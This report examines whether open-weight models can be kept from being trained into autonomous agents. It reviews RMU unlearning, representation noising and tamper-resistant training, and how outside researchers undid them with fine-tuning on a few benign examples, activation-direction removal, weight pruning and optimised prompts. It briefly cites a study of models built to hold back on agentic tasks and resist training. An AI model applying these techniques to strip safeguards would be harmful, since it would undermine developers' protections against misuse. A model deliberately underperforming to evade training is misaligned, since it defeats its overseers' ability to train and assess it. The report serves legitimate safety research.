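# What the failures of unlearning and tamper-resistant training predict for safeguards against agentic training

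## What would a safeguard against agentic training have to do?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers lose control of these models at release, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights, either by removing dangerous knowledge before release or by training the model so that its safeguards survive further training. Outside testers have broken most of these protections, often with modest effort. Another idea, which has hardly been studied, is to release a model that works as a tool but resists being trained into an autonomous agent. Most of the evidence on whether this could work comes from the protections that failed.

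### How people change a model they have downloaded

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. In supervised fine-tuning, someone collects examples of the output they want, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model produces similar output. Each adjustment, computed from a small batch of examples, is one step. Fine-tuning takes much less computing than the original training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples they had generated with a stronger model.

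LoRA (low-rank adaptation) further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added parameters. For example, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W that has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns with W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W.

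Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One score can cover a long sequence of actions, so the method suits tasks where the right action at each step is hard to specify but the final result is easy to check, such as writing software that runs.

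A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, separate programs that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters worth shipping with open models but trivial for users to disable. A company also can't take back weights it has released. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

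The remaining option is for the developer to build in protection before release. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards withstand fine-tuning and other tampering, divides defenses into those that act before release, those that act while a customer fine-tunes, and those that repair the model afterwards. Only the first group helps with open weights, because the developer cannot control what happens after release. Refusal training belongs to that group but does not last. Thinking Machines, which recently released two open-weight models, concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard. Its own staff had fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests.

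Few developers have shipped anything stronger. The table in the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) covers open-weight releases from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all of them.

### The threat model

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Engineers call the software that makes these connections scaffolding. A tool-like model does one task, such as answering a question, translating a page or writing a function, and then stops.

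A developer might release a tool-like model with open weights and want it to stay tool-like, perhaps out of a general worry about autonomous systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that models the world and makes predictions but pursues no goals. If its weights were public, the system would stay that way only until someone retrained it to pursue goals.

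An attacker would retrain the model in one of two ways. The first is supervised training on trajectories, which are records of an agent at work, from the initial instruction through each tool call and its result until the task is finished. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), which studied misbehavior in agents rather than safeguards, shows how little this requires. It used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, to imitate an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The trajectories held only instructions, tool calls and results, with no written reasoning. The second way is to reward the model directly for finishing tasks, without collecting records first.

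*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that mostly fits agentic training too. This attacker has full access to the weights, expects a defense and roughly understands how such defenses work, can choose among several training algorithms, and has enough computing power to fine-tune the model but not to repeat its whole post-training. But the attacker in the paper trains on harmful requests, whereas someone who wants an agent may have no harmful purpose, and their data will look like ordinary office work and programming. A defense therefore cannot identify agentic training by the harmfulness of its content.

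The developer also wants ordinary customers to be able to fine-tune the model. A hospital, for example, might train it to summarise notes in its house style. So the safeguard would have to let the model learn a new single task at the normal rate, but block or greatly slow learning to chain such tasks together. It would also have to cope with an attack that involves no training, in which scaffolding prompts a question-answering model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. If the model's answers are good enough, that loop is already an agent of sorts, so resistance to training helps only if the released model also performs badly inside such a loop.

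### Knowledge, propensity and skill

A model's weights can hold knowledge, propensities and skills. Whether earlier defenses tell us much about a safeguard against agentic training depends on which of these agency is.

A model that can state the default port of a common database server has a piece of knowledge. A model that asks for confirmation before deleting files, though it could delete them at once, shows a propensity. A model that can find the fault in a failing program, change the code, and keep trying until the tests pass has a skill.

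Knowledge is the easiest of these to specify, because a developer can list the facts to remove and test for each with a question. A propensity, such as refusal, is a tendency to choose one behavior over others the model is already capable of, so further training only has to shift that tendency. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities against human intentions, separate from the capabilities themselves. A skill shows only when the model performs a task, and there is no list of sentences a developer could delete to remove it.

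LawZero, a nonprofit that works on Scientist AI, counts affordances and goal-directedness among three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and they come mostly from scaffolding, which the attacker supplies. Goal-directedness combines a propensity with skills. The propensity is to carry on toward a goal when the model could hand the task back to the user. The skills include keeping a plan coherent over fifty steps, reading an error message correctly and recovering from a wrong turn. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the current practice of fine-tuning agents on trajectories that include checks and corrected failures, which teaches them the skills of planning, acting, verifying and recovering.

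How much of agency is skill probably depends on how capable the model was to begin with. If agency were only a propensity, an instruction to keep going would be enough to produce it, but a weak model given that instruction keeps going and gets lost. A strong model that already writes good code, reads documentation and writes plans may lack little except the habit of continuing. In that case the safeguard would have to protect a propensity, which refusal training already fails to do.

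### Durability and the never-trained baseline

Enough further training can undo any safeguard in open weights, so a safeguard should be judged by how hard it is to undo. Casper and colleagues describe the realistic aim as making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A safeguard's durability is how much data, compute and time an attacker needs to undo it without ruining the model. The model must remain usable because an attacker gains nothing from a ruined agent, and because a developer could otherwise make any model perfectly durable by wrecking it before release. Durability also has to be measured against the best attack anyone can find. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found that the strongest defenses hold for only several hundred steps. The UK AI Security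 Institute, a government body, estimates that current tamper-resistant fine-tuning withstands even less and can be undone with dozens of examples in minutes.

Telling whether a defense removed an ability or only hid it requires comparing the effort needed to retrain the defended model with the effort needed to train a never-trained baseline, a comparable model that never saw the material. If the defended model learns the material as slowly as the baseline does, the ability is gone, but if it learns much faster, the weights still held most of it. *SOPHON* (2024), a method for blocking fine-tuning in a chosen domain, aims for this standard, since it tries to make fine-tuning there take at least as much effort as training a model from scratch.

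Suppose a never-trained model needs 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach a given score on some test, and a defended model needs 200. The defended model needs only 2 percent of the training, so the defense left 98 percent of the learning in place. Suppose also that the same model without any defense would need 20 steps, because only its refusals stand in the way. A paper could then truthfully report that the defense made the attack take ten times as many steps, but only the comparison with the never-trained model shows how little of the learning the defense removed.

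The ratio also has a weakness, because it would look perfect at 10,000 steps against 10,000 even though attackers may be able to afford 10,000 steps. Casper and colleagues point out that several thousand steps of fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the need to gather training data would hold attackers back. For agentic training the data barrier looks low, since anyone with access to a working agent can record what it does, even if the provider's terms forbid it.

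When developers try to remove hazardous knowledge, the model has usually read the dangerous material during its original training. But the developer of a tool-like model may never have given it any agentic training. The released model is then already close to the never-trained baseline, and matching that baseline would not protect it, because a normal model readily learns to act as an agent. The safeguard would have to make the model learn *more slowly* than one that never had the skill. *SOPHON*'s goal is "as much as from scratch" "or more", and here only "or more" would be enough. If the developer did train an agent and then suppressed the result, the usual comparison with a never-trained model applies.

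### What exists, and two expectations

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a safeguard aimed at agentic training itself. This is hard to confirm, but the nearest published work all targets something else.

*Token Buncher* is the closest in method to a safeguard against agentic training. It defends against harmful fine-tuning that uses reinforcement learning, by narrowing the range of responses the model gives to harmful requests so that rewards have little variety to select from. It is also designed to keep the model easy to fine-tune on benign tasks. Agentic training consists largely of benign tasks, so a defense of this design would presumably not prevent it. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) is closer in subject matter. It makes a model forget particular tools, for example because a tool has a security flaw or has been discontinued, but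 the model may remain as good as ever at using others. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports that models which had unlearned certain facts recovered many of them once they could call tools. It trains agents not to look for those facts, which restricts the knowledge they retrieve but leaves their ability to act as agents intact.

There is less research on suppressing skills themselves. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) suppressed mathematics, Python programming and reading comprehension in several languages without any retraining. One of their two methods cut performance on the targeted skill by over 80 percent in relative terms and, for most targets, reduced performance elsewhere by less than 10 percent. Those figures don't measure how long the skill would stay hidden under fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking*,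 Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that held back on agentic tasks and resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on benign examples quickly restored the ability.

Any forecast about a safeguard against agentic training is therefore an inference from defenses that people built for other purposes, and two expectations compete.

One prediction is that a suppressed skill will come back as easily as a suppressed fact. Training that hides an ability leaves most of it in the weights, and there is no obvious reason why hiding should work better on a procedure than on a chemistry fact. It might even work worse. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning is better suited to removing specific, identifiable data than to controlling capabilities, since a model may rebuild a capability by recombining harmless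 knowledge that it kept. Planning, reading tool output and writing code are all harmless knowledge in that sense, and a useful model needs all of them.

The other expectation is that skills behave differently from facts, because a long task requires many parts to work together. There is a hint of this in the evidence on filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the original training data. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that filtering works better against complex harmful behavior, such as help with weapons, than against simple behavior, such as offensive text. A few dozen examples might restore a fact but not a fifty-step procedure.

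The two expectations are hard to tell apart by looking at a defended model, probably because errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and errors are independent and fatal, it finishes a twenty-step task about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 82 percent of the time. A defense that slightly damages each step can therefore make an agent look as if it had lost the skill, and an attacker who repairs that damage recovers nearly all of the agent's performance. But an attacker who starts from a model that never had the skill has to make every step reliable before the model begins to succeed at long tasks.

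## How were unlearning, representation noising and tamper-resistant training meant to work?

The best-known attempts to build protection into a model's weights date from 2024. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets chosen knowledge by scrambling how the model processes text about it. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text toward random noise. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's training to help the safeguard survive a real attack. Each method's inventors reported encouraging test results, but outside researchers later defeated all three.

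These methods act on a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its activation, which the next layer takes as input. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 numbers. It can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length, and it holds the information the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it.

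### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The questions cover knowledge close to weapons work, such as a precursor technique or a component, and leave out the most sensitive material.

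Li and colleagues proposed RMU to lower that score. It needs a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything else. The forget set for biology consisted of the research papers behind the test questions, and the one for cybersecurity came from documents on GitHub. They didn't train on the test questions themselves. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, since they doubted that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

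Training lowers a total loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

Here h(t) is the activation of the model in training for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model at the same place. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the developer draws once before training and then keeps. The number c is the length of the target vector c·u, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. Suppose activations had only two numbers, u were (0.6, 0.8) and c were 10. The target would be (6, 8), and a hazardous token with the activation (3, 1) would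 add 3² + 7² = 58 to the sum that the forget loss averages.

At each step the developer runs a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text through the model, computes both losses at the chosen layer, and adjusts only the weights of that layer and the two before it. To unlearn two subjects, the developer alternates between them.

If this succeeds completely, every hazardous token ends up at the same point, and the later layers cannot distinguish one hazardous sentence from another. Li and colleagues offered a slightly different explanation, that unusually large activations in the early layers are hard for later layers to process. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), a later study that attacked the method, reports that the trained model is very sensitive to keywords and that once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the activations stay distorted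 for every token that follows.

RMU did well on the test. The accuracy of Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model, fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent on the biology questions and from 49.7 to 29.0 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent, although RMU did lower scores in related subjects such as virology. After RMU, two other models, Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, scored between 28 and 34 percent on the hazardous questions. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on those fell about as much as on the public ones.

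They then checked whether the model had lost the knowledge or was only failing to state it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that make a model answer against its training. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. This second test used only one question from each subject, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

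The Center for AI Safety's web page for the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, went further than these tests and claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", while other safeguards only teach a model to withhold it. In the paper, Li and colleagues wrote more cautiously that RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it, because it changes only three layers. The loss also gives a reason to suspect this, because it sets a target for the finished model's activations and does not account for further training.

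### RepNoise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who continues training the model. It counts an attack as successful when fine-tuning pushes the model past the developer's harmfulness threshold, and a defense as viable when this takes more training steps than the attacker can run. A defended model should also behave as before on harmless tasks, resist fine-tuning on harmful examples that the developer did not use, and remain as easy as before to fine-tune on harmless data.

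Their loss has three terms:

total loss = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

The first term, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, which is low when the model predicts each next token well. The third term, ℓ_ascent, is the same loss on harmful questions and answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers. α and β set the weights of the second and third terms.

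The middle term is what distinguishes the method:

ℓ_noise = KL( p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) )

X is a harmful input and Z is the set of activations it produces, so p(Z | X) is the distribution of those activations. N(0, I) is random noise in which every number is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. In practice, Rosati and colleagues replaced KL with a related measure that they could estimate from samples, and they applied that measure layer by layer.

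The case for the noise term rests on mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Raising the loss on harmful answers lowers I(Z;Y), the information that the activations Z carry about the harmful output Y. But I(X;Z), the information they carry about the harmful input X, can stay high. The model then fails to produce the answer while its layers still represent the question in detail, and a little fine-tuning can reconnect that representation to the answer. The data processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), because the output can't carry more information about the input than the activations it is computed from. If the activations are pure noise, I(X;Z) is zero, so I(X;Y) must be zero too.

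The noise had to reach every layer because, if only the last few layers produced it, an attacker could retrain those and use the intact activations underneath. Rosati and colleagues attributed the method's success to this "depth", the degree to which it removed information about harmful text from all the layers.

However, the inequality holds for the weights as the developer releases them, and the attacker will change them. Rosati and colleagues therefore treated fine-tuning as a path through possible weight settings and asked how likely a path from the released weights is to reach weights that serve the attacker. They derived that this is least likely when I(X;Z) is smallest at the start. Because the derivation simplifies an approximate formula from earlier work, it gives a reason to expect slower recovery but can't be used to estimate how much slower.

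In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. They used three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A separate classifier then scored the model's answers, with higher scores meaning more harmful. The table gives the range of scores across the three learning rates.

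| Defense | Before the attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.74–0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Untrained model with random weights | 0.00 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.82–0.86 |

The defence evidently depended on the noise term, since the version without it ended up no better than the undefended model. In a second test, the attacker trained the model on 351 examples to continue text in a toxic way, and RepNoise resisted this attack too. Rosati and colleagues also wanted to test malicious code generation, which would have been the task closest to a skill, but they dropped it because the original models didn't refuse to write malicious code.

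In the last row of the table, a model starting from random weights picked up the harmful behavior far faster than the defended one. A safeguard against agentic training needs this kind of result, but Rosati and colleagues didn't consider the comparison useful, because the random model was mimicking harmful text from the training data and the classifier can't distinguish mimicry from competence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later researchers argued that evaluations of such lasting defenses may overstate how well they work.

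### TAR

TAR goes further by simulating the attacker during training. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) tried a precursor in *Self-Destructing Models*, training a small language model to resist learning to identify a person's gender while still being able to learn to classify professions. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a modern chat model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

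They began with a safeguard that isn't durable, which they called Random Mapping. It assigns a random vector to each token in the vocabulary and trains the model to point its activations on hazardous text along those vectors:

loss = average of (1 − |cos(h(t), r(t))|) over hazardous tokens + ordinary training loss on the retain set

Here h(t) is again the activation for token t, r(t) is the random vector assigned to that token, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. RMU pushes the activations of all hazardous tokens toward one vector at one layer, whereas Random Mapping gives each token its own vector and applies the loss in every layer. Random Mapping alone lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 27.3 percent, but after fine-tuning attacks the average score rose to 59.4 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended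 model.

The second stage makes the safeguard resist tampering. Its objective is to find weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

In this expression attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is still useless on hazardous text. L_retain combines the ordinary training loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations there away from where they were after Random Mapping. The two λs are weights, which Tamirisa and colleagues set to 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention. One round of training goes like this:

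1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along those 64 steps, for example every fourth step, measure L_TR on a separate batch of hazardous text and compute the change in weights that would lower it.
3. Average these changes, add the change that lowers L_retain, and apply the sum to the original weights.
4. Throw the copy away and start the next round.

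The 64 steps of simulated attack are the inner loop, and the update in step 3 is the outer loop. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds, or about 48,000 steps of simulated attack. As a shortcut in step 3, TAR finds the change that would have improved the attacked copy and applies it to the original, as if the attack shifted the weights by a fixed amount whatever the starting point. An exact update would require tracing how a small change in the released weights affects the end result of the attack through every step of fine-tuning, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

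### Why TAR uses entropy

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An attacker who fine-tunes a model lowers its cross-entropy, which for each token is −log p(correct), where p(correct) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The obvious defense is to maximize cross-entropy after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps, then fell and stayed low for the rest of the simulated attack.

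TAR had better results with entropy than with cross-entropy. Entropy is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is highest when the model gives all tokens equal probability. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the correct one is B. A model that gives A a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent has a cross-entropy of 4.6, which looks like a strong defense, but presumably a few steps of training can move that probability from A to B. Its entropy is only 0.17. A model that gives each token 25 percent has a cross-entropy and an entropy of 1.39. TAR trains for high entropy at each point where it samples the simulated attack. As long as entropy stays high, the attacker can't reach a low cross-entropy, because that requires the model to concentrate its probability on the right tokens.

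In the paper's example, the attacker's loss stopped falling after the first 200 steps of a test attack and stayed above 7 for all 1,000. A loss of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 percent on the correct token. On a model protected by an older unlearning method, the same attack needed only 20 steps to bring the loss down to the range where knowledge usually returns. TAR's resistance lasted far longer than the 64 attack steps simulated during training, and simulating longer attacks made it last longer still.

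Tamirisa and colleagues tested the safeguard by fine-tuning the defended models with 28 attacks, which varied in training data, learning rate, batch size and optimisation algorithm. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions, and the "after" figures are averages over the attacks.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU before | RMU after | TAR before | TAR after |
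|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

RMU lost most of its effect under these attacks, while TAR kept nearly all of its own but considerably reduced the model's general knowledge. The model could still learn harmless material. After 800 steps of fine-tuning on economics texts, the biology-protected model improved from 56.7 to 64.2 percent on economics questions and stayed at 24.0 percent on hazardous questions.

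Despite its average results, TAR did not hold against the two of the 28 attackers that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that future work could easily fix this. In one version of the paper's abstract, they wrote that attackers cannot remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps", but in another they gave the figure as hundreds.

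TAR did much worse at protecting refusals, which are a propensity. Here Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the entropy loss with one that rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, and ran only 100 rounds. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the model complied with an average of 63.9 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The older Llama 2, protected with RepNoise, complied with 74.5 percent.

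### What each method assumed about the attacker

Li and colleagues designed RMU to stop an attacker who can send prompts but can't retrain the model. They had closed models in mind, where the provider can let a customer fine-tune the model and then apply unlearning again before serving it. Their threat model explicitly excluded fine-tuning after unlearning. For open-weight models, they claimed only that unlearning stops people from using a hazardous model off the shelf, and they wrote that it doesn't address relearning.

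Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise against an attacker who has the weights and trains on harmful examples similar to the developer's own. They called it a defense against "in-distribution" attacks and claimed that it generalizes to unseen kinds of harm only if these come from the same distribution as the attacker's data. Agentic training uses mostly benign data, so such a defense probably wouldn't stop it.

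TAR was designed to resist the strongest attacker, one with full access to the weights and up to 5,000 training steps, but without the computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only supervised fine-tuning and left other kinds of tampering to future work. TAR also relied on its simulated attacks resembling real ones, and Tamirisa and colleagues tested this in one experiment. Training the model on harmless text and then on hazardous text had broken early versions of the defense. When they left this sequence out of the simulation, an attacker who used it restored biology accuracy to 63.9 percent, close to the undefended model's. When they included a 64-step version, a 1,000-step attack of the same kind reached only 24.7 percent.

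## Why do a few training examples bring removed knowledge back?

Fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge quickly because unlearning leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. Unlearning changes how the model retrieves an answer to a question, and a little further training can restore retrieval even if the training data contains none of the answers. Three groups demonstrated this in 2024. Their experiments differ mainly in how well they rule out the possibility that fine-tuning simply taught the model the material again.

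### Ten examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* attacked the copy of Zephyr-7B that RMU's inventors had published. The model answered 64.4 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9 percent afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned it with LoRA on ten examples from the retain set, which covered neighbouring subjects such as general biology. The ten examples contained none of the hazardous material, but the score rose to 61.6 percent, while the model's general knowledge score fell by less than two points.

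The team repeated the attack on two other versions of the same model. One was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less probable than in the original model. The other had ordinary refusal training on the same topics. The team also tried to restore the knowledge without fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions.

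| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting 1 to 2.4 percent of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Putting an optimised text before every question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

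The attacks without fine-tuning probably didn't work by teaching the model the removed knowledge again. Removing one direction at each layer can't supply the answers to 1,273 questions, yet it restored everything RMU had removed. Deleting about 1 percent of the weights restored about 70 percent of what had been lost. NPO resisted the attacks best, but it had lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points before any attack. RMU resisted fine-tuning no better than refusal training, which only makes a model less likely to use what it knows.

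Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models. This is a problem for a developer who wants ordinary customers to fine-tune the model, because a hospital that trains it on a thousand of its own notes might undo the unlearning by accident.

### Loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on these paragraphs, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and a second model graded the written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it to between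 5.08 and 5.2.

The same team tested how closely the training text must relate to the removed material. In a small experiment with lists of names, text in the same language and format that ended just before the removed word brought the word back every time. Lists of other names did so 20 percent of the time and gibberish 9 percent. The team concluded that relearning works better when the text correlates with what the model unlearned.

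*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this. The paper that introduced the BLUR benchmark had reported that text closer in topic restores more. But BLUR's on-topic sets were larger than its off-topic sets, so the on-topic runs included more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded each run's best score, most of the on-topic advantage disappeared. On one test about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the forgotten answers about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

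They argue that the form of the fine-tuning examples matters more than their topic. Their main test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, fine-tuned it, and checked whether it could again give those ten authors' full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for full names, as the test did, but of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the training loss on the data to be forgotten, fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors never restored a name, even though some contained the names. Fine-tuning on the full-name questions about other authors restored names within a few steps.

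As a defense, Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning, and the models then recovered less of the removed knowledge during later training. If they are right, developers who unlearn from uniformly worded questions partly teach the model to avoid a sentence pattern, and training on any data in that pattern can undo that avoidance.

### Separating recovery from teaching

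Fine-tuning text that answers none of the test questions might still help a model work out the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed their experiment to rule this out by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which various twentieth-century events happened. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V. A developer applies unlearning to both sets, then an attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V.

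If a model has truly lost the date a bridge opened, teaching it the date an unrelated treaty was signed can't bring the bridge's date back. Any rise in accuracy on V must therefore come from information still in the weights, apart from what the model gains by getting used to the question format. Testing on V also avoids a problem with counting fine-tuning steps. Retraining a model on the test facts themselves always raises accuracy, so the evaluator has to decide how fast a rise would be suspicious.

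Deeb and Roger also defined what complete removal would mean. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, Y is the true answer, θ is the original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is again the mutual information. In other words, someone who studied the unlearned weights could do no better than guess. Accuracy on V above the guessing level shows that the mutual information is above zero.

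They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the historical years, general exam questions from MMLU, a filtered version of WMDP, and randomly generated birthdays. They split each set into five parts of 157 facts, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. They unlearned from ordinary prose but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so any recovery had to carry over from one format to another. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

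For the three sets that the model had learned during its original training, the attack recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates that figure. A model that scored 60 percent before losing all the knowledge would still get about 25 percent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 42 percent. For that model, an 88 percent recovery rate would mean regaining roughly four-fifths of the knowledge, measured as accuracy above guessing. Accuracy often came back even when Deeb and Roger dropped the retain set and let unlearning damage the model, so the need to keep the model useful doesn't explain the failure.

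Two checks by Deeb and Roger support the design. First, they took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others never exceeded 31.2 percent, so the procedure teaches very little by itself. Second, they built a model that they knew still held the birthdays after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they unlearned while holding the first half fixed, so the facts had to stay there. Accuracy on the birthdays dropped from 98 percent to 35 percent, and after retraining on some of them it returned to 83 percent on the others.

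The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on T might not recover any of the facts in V, even though the weights still held them. A low score after retraining therefore doesn't show that unlearning worked, though a high score does show that it failed.

The one exception to the general result came when Deeb and Roger had added the birthdays by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers then kept the recovery rate below 35 percent, and only RMU still showed high recovery. Fine-tuning may make relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Many unlearning studies, including TOFU, test on facts the researchers have just added to the model, which probably makes unlearning look more durable than it is.

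### What unlearning leaves in the weights

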